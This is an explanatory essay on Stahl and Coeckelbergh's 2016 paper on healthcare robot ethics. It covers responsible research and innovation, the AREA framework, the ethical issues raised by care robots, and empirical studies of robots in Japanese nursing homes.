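# Stahl and Coeckelbergh on the ethics of healthcare robotics

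## The 2016 paper and the ideas it builds on

Healthcare robots are robots used in medicine, rehabilitation, therapy or care. They raise moral questions that robots in a car factory do not, partly because many of the people who deal with them are ill or frail, and partly because many people think of care as something one human owes another. Bernd Carsten Stahl and Mark Coeckelbergh discuss these questions, and how researchers should deal with them, in *Ethics of healthcare robotics: Towards responsible research and innovation*, published in 2016 in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (volume 86, pages 152 to 161).

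Stahl studies the ethics and governance of computing research. Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology who had already written about assistive technology in health care and about whether robots that display emotions deceive their users. In the paper they list the ethical issues that healthcare robots raise, from the loss of human contact to the handling of private data. They then argue for dealing with these issues through responsible research and innovation (RRI), a way of governing research in which researchers and the people affected shape its aims and results together. They criticize the usual ethics of robotics as too remote from the places where people make and use robots.

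This account of the 2016 paper is based on a restatement that Stahl published in 2018 and on works that cite the paper, not on the paper itself. It therefore paraphrases Stahl and Coeckelbergh's position without quoting the original text.

### Healthcare robots and care robots

"Healthcare robot" is a broad term that covers both a robotic arm in an operating theatre and a machine that helps a stroke patient exercise a weak hand. A care robot provides care or supports the people who provide it. Care robots overlap with medical robots and with social robots, which people build for conversation and company. Stahl has not thought it worth drawing exact lines between these categories, as he is more interested in the worries that such machines provoke.

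Some of these machines are now at work. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) is about social robots that look after older people in Germany. In some facilities they have become a regular part of daily life, chatting with residents and reminding them to take their medicine. According to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), an Italian hospital has a 1.2-metre-tall robot that can bring patients bottles of water, show them the way to a treatment room or stand in for a doctor who is working remotely. Its tasks fall on both sides of the blurred line between care and medicine, since fetching water is care but standing in for a doctor is closer to medicine.

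Private homes are harder for robots. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one that does this, but it also calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike mostly a pipe dream still, though some developers are getting closer. The tasks in the German and Italian examples are modest. A good deal of the ethical debate has been about machines that would do much more, such as robots that look after a person with no human involved. Distinguishing between the two makes it easier to judge how urgent a given worry is.

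### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions people face in making and using robots. In the related field of machine ethics, researchers try to build moral reasoning into the machines themselves.

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) look for an answer specific to each robot and care practice rather than a general yes or no, because different robots affect different values in different practices. They want ethicists to work out how each robot affects each value, starting from the nature of the healthcare activity. On this approach, a robot that lifts a patient out of bed may well deserve a different verdict from one that keeps her company. People such as the managers who buy the robot or the engineers who design it have to make that judgment.

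Suppose a robot reminds a resident to take her tablets and she refuses. Whether the robot should accept her refusal, ask again in an hour or call a nurse is a question of machine ethics. Her refusal may be a competent adult's free choice or a sign of confusion, and the tablets may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Whoever programs the robot has to give it either a rule for such cases or a method of weighing them up. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction, are the best-known rules of this sort. Whether anyone can build real ethical reasoning into a machine is disputed.

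The fields overlap at one point, because somebody must first decide whether a robot should make the decision about the tablets at all, which is a question for robot ethics. Stahl and Coeckelbergh's paper belongs to robot ethics. They recommend a way for people to conduct research, and it would apply equally to a robot with no moral reasoning.

### Responsible research and innovation

The idea of RRI developed in European science policy. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021), in *An unfinished journey?*, trace it to a loss of public trust around the turn of the century, after BSE ("mad cow disease"), dioxins in poultry and the dispute over genetically modified crops. With the crops, governments and companies had involved the public too little and had not taken lay people's concerns seriously enough. Officials wanted to do better with nanotechnology. They were also dissatisfied with the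 existing practice of paying scholars to assess the ethical, legal and social aspects of a technology while the scientists carried on with their work.

In May 2011 the European Commission invited academics and officials to a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation". Few if any of them had heard of the term, and the Commission's director for the European Research Area opened the meeting by asking them to help define it.

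In the same year, René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the Commission, proposed the definition that most authors now cite. He describes RRI as an open, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society become responsive to one another. Together they consider whether the innovation process and its marketable products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, so that scientific and technical advances have a proper place in society.

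Von Schomberg's definition requires innovators to be "responsive" to the people their work affects. A company that surveys nurses about a care robot only after launching it has asked for their opinions too late to change anything important. The requirement applies to both sides, so nurses and patients who help to shape the robot share responsibility for how it turns out. The process counts too, so a popular robot could still come out of an irresponsible project, for instance if its makers had tested it on people with dementia who did not understand what was happening.

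Owen and colleagues stress that RRI was supposed to direct research towards problems that society wants solved, as well as limit its risks. European policymakers had listed ageing societies among those problems in the Lund Declaration of 2009, which makes care robots an obvious candidate for RRI. The people involved are still supposed to discuss whether robots are the right answer to ageing.

### The AREA framework

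Von Schomberg's definition does not tell engineers what to do in practice, so many researchers use a framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's robotics research, adopted the framework as policy a year later under the acronym AREA: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Stahl uses this version of RRI in his later work on care robots.

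For example, a team might want to build a robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine.

The team begins by anticipating, which means describing and analysing the robot's possible effects, intended or not. EPSRC tells researchers to raise possibilities that nobody would otherwise discuss, not to try to predict the future. The team might notice, for example, that nurses who no longer come round with a reminder will also no longer see, at that hour, that a resident looks unwell. ORBIT's *The Six Keys of RRI*, a guide from a British body that supports RRI in computing, concedes that nobody can know all the consequences of a piece of research. Past experience still helps researchers foresee some of them, as do their own hopes for the work, which British funders have usually required them to write down. ORBIT's test is whether this thinking affects the design of the research.

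Reflection concerns the purposes and assumptions behind the project, such as whether the team wants residents to be healthier or wants the home to manage with fewer staff. ORBIT's questions under this heading include whether the research is necessary at all and whether a quite different approach would solve the problem. Most people are poor at seeing their own biases, so ORBIT recommends reflecting with others, for example with an advisory board or at fixed review points.

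Engagement opens all this up to stakeholders, which in RRI means anyone who affects a technology or is affected by it. In a care home they include residents, relatives and nurses as well as the engineers. Finally, the team has to act. For EPSRC, this means using what the team has learned to influence the direction of the research. The team might keep the nurse's morning round and leave only the later reminders to the robot, or it might drop the robot. The other three parts serve no purpose if the team would have built the same machine whatever anyone said.

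EPSRC deliberately leaves the details open. It accepts that different fields need different approaches and that a detailed exercise would sometimes be premature or even unwarranted, though in other cases it may insist on one. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also leaves a lot to the researchers whose judgement is in question. AREA has no rule about how many residents to consult, or what to do when residents and engineers disagree. Stahl, Marina Jirotka and other colleagues later tried to make the framework more practical by combining its four parts with four headings (process, product, purpose and people) in a grid, with guiding questions in each cell.

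### The European Commission's six keys

The Commission instead broke RRI down into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. Gender equality covers the make-up of research teams and the content of their work, since engineers have built products such as voice recognition without taking differences between men and women into account. Science education includes visits by researchers to schools. Open access means that anyone can read the results without paying. Governance refers to the procedures an organisation uses to encourage responsible research among its own staff.

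ORBIT suggests that AREA covers how to do RRI and the keys cover what it contains. Owen and colleagues are more critical. They argue that the keys were existing lines of work in the Commission's "Science in Society" programme, not derived from the idea of RRI, and that presenting them as RRI gave the programme and its staff some continuity. The keys fitted poorly with early writing on RRI, which had called for opening up research but had not meant open access to journals in particular. The early writers had also discussed including people, though not gender, and had said very little about science education. Above all, the keys lost the ambition to let society help decide what innovation is for.

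Researchers developing a care robot could have a balanced team, make all their publications free to read, send their engineers into schools and obtain proper consent from every test subject without ever asking whether care home residents would rather have more nurses. On a generous reading, that question fits under the ethics or public engagement key, and ORBIT's own description of the ethics key includes people's concerns about research and the needs of society. But the six keys don't require researchers to ask it, whereas AREA makes it hard to avoid. Stahl, too, considers the Commission's version somewhat narrower than the academic one.

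Owen and colleagues are not neutral, since von Schomberg wrote the 2011 definition, the other two helped to write the 2013 framework, and all three say they want to recover some of the original vision. They acknowledge that researchers recognised the keys and that officials could put them into practice and measure them. They also report that universities and other institutions have taken up both forms of RRI unevenly, the keys across Europe and the 2013 framework in the UK, so the broader version has not obviously done better in practice.

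Even the list of keys changed. Officials dropped governance because they found it too hard to implement, and a later summary by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house science service, lists the remaining five. An expert group that the Commission appointed in 2014 to find ways of measuring RRI worked with eight areas, adding sustainability and social justice to the original six.

When Stahl and Coeckelbergh published their paper, RRI was official European policy and well funded. The Commission had made it a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, and set aside €462 million for the part of the programme that dealt with science and society. RRI is much less visible in the successor programme, Horizon Europe.

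### An imagined robot

Stahl had already tried out RRI on a fictional care robot. In *The empathic care robot*, Stahl, McBride and colleagues (2014) wrote a science fiction prototype, a short piece of fiction that presents a technology nobody has built yet so that readers can think about it in a concrete setting. Their robot has "affective capabilities", meaning capabilities to do with emotion. They took the ethical problems from an earlier European project on emerging information technologies and used the story to explore how RRI might deal with them in practice. They also expected RRI to cause controversies of its own, and discussed these alongside the dilemma of the robot.

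Fiction can show who would have to talk to whom and where they would probably disagree, but it cannot show that a real manufacturer would listen or that anyone in a real care home would be better off as a result. In the 2016 paper, Stahl and Coeckelbergh turned from this one invented machine to healthcare robots in general.

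## The ethical issues the authors identified

Stahl and Coeckelbergh sort nine ethical issues into three groups. The first two issues concern the vision behind healthcare robots, in which machines take over work that people now do. Five more arise when people interact with robots: autonomy, roles and tasks, responsibility, deception and trust. The last two, privacy and safety, arise with most information technology. Philosophers had raised most of these worries before 2016.

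### Replacing workers and replacing care

Stahl and Coeckelbergh are unsure whether technology can solve the shortage of carers, or whether it should. The usual argument for care robots is that there are more and more old people and too few carers, so machines will have to fill the gap. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) describes the care workforce in the United States as underpaid and marginalized. In these conditions, technology appeals to worried families, care homes that cannot find staff and the companies that would profit.

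The first issue Stahl and Coeckelbergh identify is that robots could replace workers. Suppose a care home buys a lifting robot that lets one aide do a job that used to take two. If the home could never fill the second post, nobody loses anything. If it does have a second aide, it could dismiss her, or it could keep her on to spend the time with residents, who would benefit. The same robot's effect on labour therefore depends largely on the employer.

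The second issue is "cold" care, which meets a patient's needs without any human warmth. For example, machines could complete the tasks of care by bringing a man his meals, tablets and clean sheets on time, while he speaks to nobody until the evening. Stahl and Coeckelbergh also worry that both carers and patients come to be treated as objects in such an arrangement.

Much of this goes back to three claims in Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006). The first is that almost every task in the care of older people has a social side, which robots cannot supply. Even cleaning has one, because a lonely person may look forward to the cleaner's visit. They also predict that robots would reduce human contact even if they only did menial jobs, since care providers are short of money and would cut staff. Their third claim, which they call more controversial, is that it is unethical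 to offer people a robot's imitation of company in place of real company.

Other authors have concentrated on the extreme case of care entirely by robots. Amanda and Noel Sharkey warned in "Granny and the robots" (2010) that old people might lose human contact. In a later article for a general audience, *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?* (2014), they ask readers whether they would like to be left exclusively to robots, which cannot empathize. Coeckelbergh had questioned in 2010 whether robots could have emotions at all. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that care entirely by robots would be a dystopia, judged by objective elements of welfare rather than by how happy people are. These are good reasons not to leave a person's care entirely to machines, but they have little bearing on a home with a few monitoring robots and a full staff. Sparrow and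 Sparrow's economic prediction does apply to such a home and, unlike their third claim, can be tested.

### Why the answer depends on the activity

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe propose judging each robot by the care activity it is used in, based on a distinction from the philosophy of action. An activity is goal-directed if its main point is a result outside the activity, such as a patient's recovery after surgery. It is practice-oriented if the point lies largely in doing it, as when friends spend an evening together. Most care activities are both goal-directed and practice-oriented.

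Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe give the example of lifting a patient out of bed. As a goal-directed activity, it means moving her safely to a wheelchair at the right angle and speed. It is also a moment when the carer looks her in the eye, notices how she is and earns the trust that will later make her honest about her symptoms. Nobody can separate these two aspects, because they happen at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate and would generally let the patient choose between a carer's help and getting up alone with a machine.

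Their other example is collecting urine samples from children on chemotherapy. Here, fetching the sample can be separated from the rest of the nurse's care, because it adds nothing to her attentiveness. It also exposes her to toxins that can pass through the skin. They describe a hypothetical "wee-bot" that fetches the sample from the toilet only after a nurse has confirmed that she is there, then reports back to her. The robot makes the nurse safer but may not save her much time, so this design would be of little use to a hospital that wanted to cut staff.

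The approach has limits, some of which its authors point out. A nursing home cannot follow every resident's preference. Like Sparrow and Sparrow, the authors also fear that economic pressure could make human care unaffordable, so that a choice between human and machine would mean little. They therefore want political and social safeguards for people who refuse robots.

### Evidence from Japanese nursing homes

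Japan is the best place to test the two replacement worries, because its government has promoted care robots for years. For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024; published in *Labour Economics* in January 2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes there in early 2020 and again in 2022. They asked about robots, staffing, the tasks robots performed and the quality of care.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that homes with 10 per cent more robots had 0.24 per cent more employees and about 0.3 per cent more caregivers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, which give staff real-time information about residents. Doubling their number was associated with roughly 1.2 extra caregivers or nurses per home. Staff also left less often in homes with more robots. The gains were mostly among non-regular workers, who have flexible contracts with fewer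 benefits and often work part-time.

The results for residents were mostly good too. Homes that adopted robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers (bed sores). Lee and colleagues also found that care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, which is roughly the opposite of cold care. The exception was mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities and were associated with more falls. The researchers suspect that frail people fall more when they use new machines to move about more.

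These findings don't prove that the robots caused the differences. A good manager might buy robots, keep her staff and prevent bed sores, in which case the robots would have contributed little to the results. Bias can also make robots look less effective than they are, since a home that is desperate for staff has more reason to buy them. Lee and colleagues adjusted for management practices, size and location, but they could not adjust for factors they had not measured.

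The same team and a co-author tried to get closer to cause and effect in a second paper, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). They used a nationally representative 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 per cent of which had at least one robot. They relied on regional subsidies, which made some homes more likely to own robots but had nothing to do with how well those homes were run. Many of Japan's 47 prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to about $1,000, and each planned to subsidize a different number.

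Economists call such a factor an instrument. Homes in prefectures with many planned subsidies were more likely to have a robot. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, any staffing difference associated with the subsidies must come from the robots. Eggleston and colleagues compared the labour markets of prefectures with and without subsidies and found no noticeable difference.

| | Ordinary comparison | With subsidies as instrument |
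|---|---|---|
| Staff in homes with robots | 3 to 8 per cent more | 28 per cent more care workers, 39 per cent more nurses |
| Who accounts for the increase | Partly regular staff | Non-regular staff only |

With the instrument, the number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The estimate for regular employees was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say they had trouble keeping staff.

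The researchers explain the gap between the two columns by saying that homes with hiring difficulties tend to buy robots, which hides the benefit in an ordinary comparison. That is plausible, but a flawed instrument could produce the same pattern, for example if keen prefectures also helped their homes in ways that nobody recorded. The survey also did not cover working hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would count as having more staff but might provide no more care. A Stanford news item about the paper, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, overstates the evidence on quality in its title, because the researchers did not directly measure how residents fared and inferred it from staffing and retention.

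The setting also matters. Japanese care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the country's overall labour market, and every home in the 2017 sample was a non-profit, so these employers have little reason to dismiss anyone. Sparrow and Sparrow were writing about Australia, where a third of providers were for-profit.

The two studies are decent evidence that care workers in Japan have not lost their jobs to robots. They are weaker evidence about how robots affect human contact. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said that the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits may let residents sleep undisturbed, but may also deprive some of their only company.

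### Autonomy and moral reasoning

In the second group, autonomy means how much the robot does without human input. A surgical arm under a surgeon's control has very little, while a robot that patrols a corridor and decides whom to wake has a good deal more.

In "Granny and the robots", the Sharkeys imagine an old woman who starts to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard. A robot could warn her or gently hold her back. They think a robot might reasonably give a first warning, but fear that restraint is a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". In another of their cases, a mentally competent person asks a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe reply that a human helper who respected his autonomy would face the same conflict between freedom and life, so the problem is not unique to robots.

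Some philosophers argue that robots acting unsupervised in such situations need a capacity for moral reasoning. Whether anyone can build that capacity is disputed, largely because people disagree about what moral reasoning is. A program might be capable of it if it consists of weighing considerations such as the woman's wishes against the height of the chair, but weighing them correctly would not be enough if moral reasoning requires caring what happens to her.

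### Roles, tasks and responsibility

The issue of roles and tasks is about which jobs robots should do and how that changes everyone else's work. For example, if a robot measures everyone's blood pressure, nurses may become less skilled at it.

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, August 2026) reports on 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile. They watched videos of four robots, which deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people walk. They rated each robot and answered open questions. All four received high average ethical ratings, at least 5.8 out of 7, but the walking aid scored higher than the vital-signs and bed robots. Participants tended to see the walking aid as adding to what a patient can do. One participant complained that the vital-signs robot would make trainees and nurses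 lazier.

Responsibility concerns who must answer, morally and legally, for what a robot does. Suppose a delivery robot brings the wrong drug to a room and a hurried nurse administers it. The designer, the seller, the hospital and the nurse may all have contributed, and Stahl and Coeckelbergh mention that the robot might also bear some blame.

Participants in the 2026 study thought of much the same case but did not agree on an answer. They wanted hospitals to make clear who is accountable before a robot arrives, and many insisted that human carers should always be responsible for decisions about a patient's health. This is hard on carers, because a nurse would have to answer for a machine whose workings she cannot inspect. One participant also pointed out that somebody would have to watch the bed robot throughout, and the time this takes could cancel the gain in productivity. The wee-bot's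 design has a similar weakness, because it keeps a nurse accountable for the sample without giving her much control over the robot. However, Londoño and colleagues asked participants about videos, and people who have been through a real accident may assign blame differently.

### Deception and trust

Here, a robot deceives someone if it leads them to a false belief about what it is or what it feels. The standard example is Paro, a robot seal. A woman with dementia strokes Paro and believes that it is alive and fond of her. Nobody has told her this, and she is calmer as a result of believing it.

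Sparrow and Sparrow think replacing real company with a robot is wrong, however well the person feels. Coeckelbergh took up the question in 2012, and he and Stahl later described the problem as one of understanding, since vulnerable people may not understand how the technology works. There is also some evidence that these robots help. When Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata filmed care home residents with the robot Paro, the residents socialized more with one another and showed less physical stress. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, a review of 248 publications, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) treat the question as unsettled because some of the benefits may depend on a false belief about the robot. People who object to deception only for its harmful effects may accept it in return for these benefits, but those who think it wrong in itself will not.

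Trust is a separate problem. When a robot takes over a task from a nurse, the patient may trust it as they trusted the nurse, whether or not it deserves that trust. A resident might know that she is talking to a machine but overestimate what it can do. At night she tells it that her chest feels tight, as she would tell a nurse. It gives a soothing answer and she goes back to sleep, but no alarm goes off because the software didn't recognize a symptom. Robots can also damage trust between people. Some authors in the review fear that residents will lose confidence in carers who use robots to watch them.

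### Privacy and safety

Privacy and data protection cover which data a robot collects, how its operators store them, who sees and owns them, and what happens to them later. A monitoring robot might let a man with early dementia stay in his own home by alerting his daughter at once if he falls. She may also learn who visits him and when he gets up at night. Sparrow and Sparrow thought that people might prefer occasional checks by a robot to fixed cameras in their living rooms. Some later authors go further and argue that a robot is less intrusive than a person because it has no interest in what it sees, but anyone who watches its recordings does have such an interest.

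Safety means robots should not injure people, many of whom are frail in this setting. Sparrow and Sparrow observed that a robot strong enough to lift a person is heavy enough to crush one, which is why factories keep industrial robots away from workers. They thought it very unlikely that robots would do much lifting in aged care in the near or medium term. Eleven years later, 7.7 per cent of the Japanese homes in the 2017 survey had robots that help with transfers, and more than half of those homes had a type the carer wears.

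Lifting patients by hand is also dangerous, mainly for the carer's back. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 Japanese nursing home managers in January 2020, and over 85 per cent agreed that transfer robots reduce the physical burden on workers. A hard case would be a robot that prevents many back injuries but drops patients slightly more often than two aides would. The principle of avoiding harm doesn't settle whether to use such a robot, because the harms fall on different people.

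The two issues in this group also overlap. Giansanti and Gulino (2021), in *The Cybersecurity and the Care Robots*, note that an attack on a robot's software can injure people physically or psychologically as well as leak data.

### What the list leaves out

Leineweber and colleagues searched the literature in early 2023 and found at least 60 broad ethical aspects, compared with nine in the 2016 list. The difference is smaller than it looks because they count effects on patients, carers and society separately, and often list one topic twice, as a hazard and as an opportunity. They also cover only social robots for older people, whereas Stahl and Coeckelbergh's subject includes surgery and rehabilitation.

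Still, the earlier list omits several things, most obviously the good that robots might do. The review describes both benefits and harms for privacy, independence and social contact. For example, a robot may isolate one resident but give another something to talk about with her grandchildren. The reviewers also list the failure to use a beneficial robot as a hazard, which could not be derived from a list of worries alone.

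The 2016 list has a heading for machine autonomy but none for patient autonomy. The reviewers ask who should decide for people with cognitive impairments and whether a robot may ever act without consent in order to protect someone. They also include stigma, since a toy-like robot can make an adult feel like a child. Finally, they worry that a society that leaves care to machines will get less practice in compassion.

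Fair access has no heading of its own in the 2016 list either. It mattered to the carers in the 2026 study. Those in Mexico and Chile mostly asked who could afford the robots, while those in the United States worried more about biased algorithms.

Leineweber and colleagues' list is longer, but not necessarily a better guide. They warn that much of the debate is speculative and that many claims about benefits and harms lack empirical support. They did not assess the quality of the publications or rank the issues, because no accepted method exists for either. They leave it to whoever has to decide about a particular robot to weigh the issues.

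## The argument for responsible research and innovation

Stahl and Coeckelbergh's list shows what could go wrong with healthcare robots, but not who should do something about it or when. Their answer is RRI. Their argument, as a reconstruction from later accounts, runs roughly like this:

1. Healthcare robots raise serious ethical issues, such as the nine on the list.
2. The usual ethics of robotics is often distant from the places where people develop robots and use them.
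3. RRI gives researchers ways to find such issues and deal with them while a robot is still in development.
4. Researchers should therefore pursue the ethics of healthcare robots through RRI.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Ethicists who are too far from practice could spend more time in hospitals, and governments could write stricter rules for robots. The argument needs a further assumption, that RRI does better than these alternatives or at least adds something to them.

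### A monitoring robot in a nursing home

Suppose engineers are developing a robot that watches over nursing home residents at night and alerts the nurse on duty when someone gets out of bed. One resident has fallen twice. She gets up most nights to sit by the window, and she has told the staff she wants to be left alone there.

A researcher in machine ethics would ask what a care home's robot should do when a resident who has already fallen twice gets up. It could alert the nurse at once, wait a few minutes or speak to the resident first, and its programmers need some way to weigh her privacy against the risk of a third fall. A researcher in robot ethics would ask whether the home should monitor her bedroom at all, who may see the data, and whether nurses will stop looking in on residents because they expect the robot to call them.

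A philosopher could answer all of these questions well without meeting the engineers, who could finish the robot without reading the answers. RRI is meant to prevent that. It adds little to the questions themselves, but it affects when people ask them, who takes part and whether the answers change the robot.

The grid that combines AREA with process, product, purpose and people comes from Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*. They based the four headings on interviews with computing researchers and others in the UK. "People", for example, reflects the problem that so many hands contribute to a piece of software that it is hard to hold any one person to account. ORBIT's *Area 4P Framework* supplies general questions for the grid. For the night robot, a team might fill it in like this:

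| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is it acceptable to test the robot on residents with dementia? | What happens when several alarms go off at once? | Is the aim fewer falls or fewer night staff? | Has the team included night nurses and relatives? |
| **Reflect** | When will the team stop to review its own work? | Could managers use the data to check up on nurses? | Would another nurse solve the problem better? | Who takes responsibility if an alarm fails? |
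| **Engage** | How can residents with poor memory or hearing take part? | What do residents and nurses think of the prototype? | Do they want night monitoring at all? | Who decides what the team works on? |
| **Act** | Can the plan and budget still change? | Which features will the team alter or remove? | Would the team stop if residents preferred more staff? | Who reports back to the people consulted? |

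ORBIT recommends scenarios for anticipation, which are stories about different but equally plausible futures. In one, the nurse reaches every resident in time. In another, she gets so many false alarms that she turns down the robot's sensitivity, and it misses a real fall. Reflection includes thinking about deliberate misuse. ORBIT also suggests placing a social scientist or humanities scholar in the laboratory to raise questions during the technical work.

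ORBIT's scale of stakeholder engagement runs from consultation, the weakest form, such as a survey of nurses, to giving stakeholders a place in running the project. A night nurse might tell the engineers that several residents get up on purpose, and the engineers could then add a button that lets a resident postpone the alert for ten minutes. A philosopher could also have thought of the button, but would have been less likely to know that anyone needed it.

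### How distant robot ethics is from practice

There is little direct evidence that robot ethics is remote. Giansanti and Gulino repeat the claim in their review of care robots and cybersecurity, but they take it from Stahl and Coeckelbergh and do not test it. Some work in robot ethics was already close to the contexts of use by 2016. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, for example, built their case for the "wee-bot" on the details of what nurses do. However, their robot was hypothetical, so their work was still some way from any engineering team.

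Other researchers see no opposition between robot ethics and RRI. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) define responsible robotics as applying responsible innovation to robots, from design and manufacture to repair and recycling, with the aim of the most benefit to society and the least harm to the environment. They give robot ethics an important role in this practice.

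They illustrate their approach with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman who has a robot to help her live at home, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. Investigators discover that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her flat. It had announced the fault aloud, but Rose probably did not understand it. A cleaner had also been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked because its signal went through the same hub.

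The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail at one of its main jobs. They recommend a backup connection through the mobile network and want the robot to report faults to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. They also advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. A general discussion of responsibility for robots would probably miss the disinfectant problem, so the story supports Stahl and Coeckelbergh's point about contexts of use. But the story comes from people who do robot ethics, which makes the contrast between robot ethics and RRI harder to maintain.

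Stahl and Coeckelbergh can drop most of that contrast and keep their argument, which only requires that robot ethics is often distant, not that it has to be. Jirotka and colleagues present RRI as a way of linking existing activities, such as participatory design, research ethics and professional codes. Robot ethics can be one of these activities. The argument then supports a more modest conclusion, that ethicists should do more of their work inside development projects, with the people affected.

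RRI would need their help in any case. If most residents want the night robot and one woman objects, engagement will reveal the disagreement but won't settle whether the majority may overrule her, which requires arguing about privacy and consent. Jirotka and colleagues accept that people in democracies usually disagree about what is acceptable, and don't expect RRI to produce a universal definition of responsible research.

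### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipation faces a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If the night robot leads nurses to visit residents less often, the engineers may not find out until nursing homes have cut their night staff. To remove the robot, the homes would then have to hire nurses, whom they may be unable to find.

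Some of the computing researchers whom Jirotka and colleagues interviewed between 2011 and 2013 doubted that they should try to predict the effects of their work. They pointed out that the risks of basic research can only be identified when somebody uses the results, and that companies and users then adapt a technology in unforeseen ways. Software can also spread widely on the day of its release, which leaves little time for oversight.

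Jirotka and colleagues reply that anticipation is achievable if researchers limit its scope and use specific techniques for imagining possible futures. They say perfect foresight was never the aim. This is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to detect, because a team that imagined five futures and missed the one that happened can still say it practiced anticipation.

A stronger reply relies on action more than on foresight. Collingridge himself favoured flexible decisions and learning by trial and error. A nursing home could try the night robot for six months, keep the staff rota unchanged and count the nurses' visits before making any permanent commitment. It would then see the effects while they were still easy to respond to. ORBIT recommends flexible project management for similar reasons, but concedes that this is often difficult in academic projects because funders pay for a plan that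 covers several years.

The research team does not control the rota either. In *Responsible Assessments*, a Norwegian thesis on assistive technology, Thorstensen (2020) identifies gaps in how municipalities innovate, at points where they make decisions about values. Thorstensen thinks more structured assessments could improve these decisions. This matters because some of the issues on Stahl and Coeckelbergh's list, such as the replacement of workers, depend heavily on what happens after the engineers have finished.

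Some harms are easy to foresee, but nobody is responsible for dealing with them. De Togni, Catanzariti and colleagues (2026), in *REALIGN Toolkit*, describe Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot for older people in South Korea who live alone. It reminds them to eat and take their medicine, and care workers can follow its use through a monitoring system. By November 2025, more than 12,000 of these robots were in people's homes, most of them through public welfare programmes. Welfare centres have two-year contracts with the manufacturer. When a contract ends, an older person may suddenly lose a robot that the programme presented as a grandchild. No clear structure determines who should maintain the robots, collect them or manage their data. These problems were foreseeable from the length of the contracts, so the Collingridge dilemma does not excuse the failure to plan for them.

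### RRI in a robot development project

For years there was little evidence on whether RRI works in practice. In 2020, Thorstensen still described it as little studied in health and assistive technology.

In *Embedding responsible innovation into R&D practices*, Lukkien, Nap and colleagues (2024) tried responsible innovation in a project developing a socially assistive robot, which helps people mainly through social interaction. They used participatory action research, in which researchers work with the people they study to change a practice as well as understand it. Through interviews, workshops and online questionnaires, they explored with the team what responsible innovation could contribute and what team members thought of it.

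The team made some deliberate efforts to address concerns about privacy, control and energy consumption, which Lukkien and colleagues call modest. They also identified four barriers, some of them connected:

- The approach lacked an "action perspective". In the case of the night robot, a team might agree that privacy matters and still not know what to do on Monday morning.
- Responsible innovation was noncommittal, so people could take it or leave it.
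- People mistook co-design, in which users help to design a product, for the whole of responsible innovation.
- The groups working on different tasks were not well integrated. A concern that comes up in a workshop with nurses is of little use if it never reaches the programmers.

Responsible research and innovation is easily confused with co-design because both involve consulting users. In a related case study, Lukkien (2024) compared the results of a co-design process with those of an exercise in responsible innovation. When co-design concentrates on opportunities, it may leave gaps in a team's knowledge of social and ethical effects. For example, residents who help to design the night robot might choose its voice and colour without anyone asking how it will affect the night shift.

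This evidence gives only limited support to the claim that RRI has effective mechanisms. The improvements were real, but the researchers were there to encourage them, and we cannot tell from a single case what the team would have done alone. Lukkien and colleagues recommend participatory action research to overcome the four barriers, although they met these barriers while using it. In defence of RRI, three of the barriers concern how people organised the work, and a funder could help address them, for instance by making part of a grant depend on what the team changed.

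### Four years in Munich

A project at the Technical University of Munich had more time and more people. From 2020 to 2024, ethicists, legal scholars and researchers in science and technology studies (the social study of science) joined a robotics initiative for the care of older people. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*. The initiative had 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers under six senior scientists, and its main robot was GARMI, a humanoid for tasks such as telemedicine and rehabilitation. Two of the roboticists were full members of the embedded team, which had its own funding and so did not depend on its hosts.

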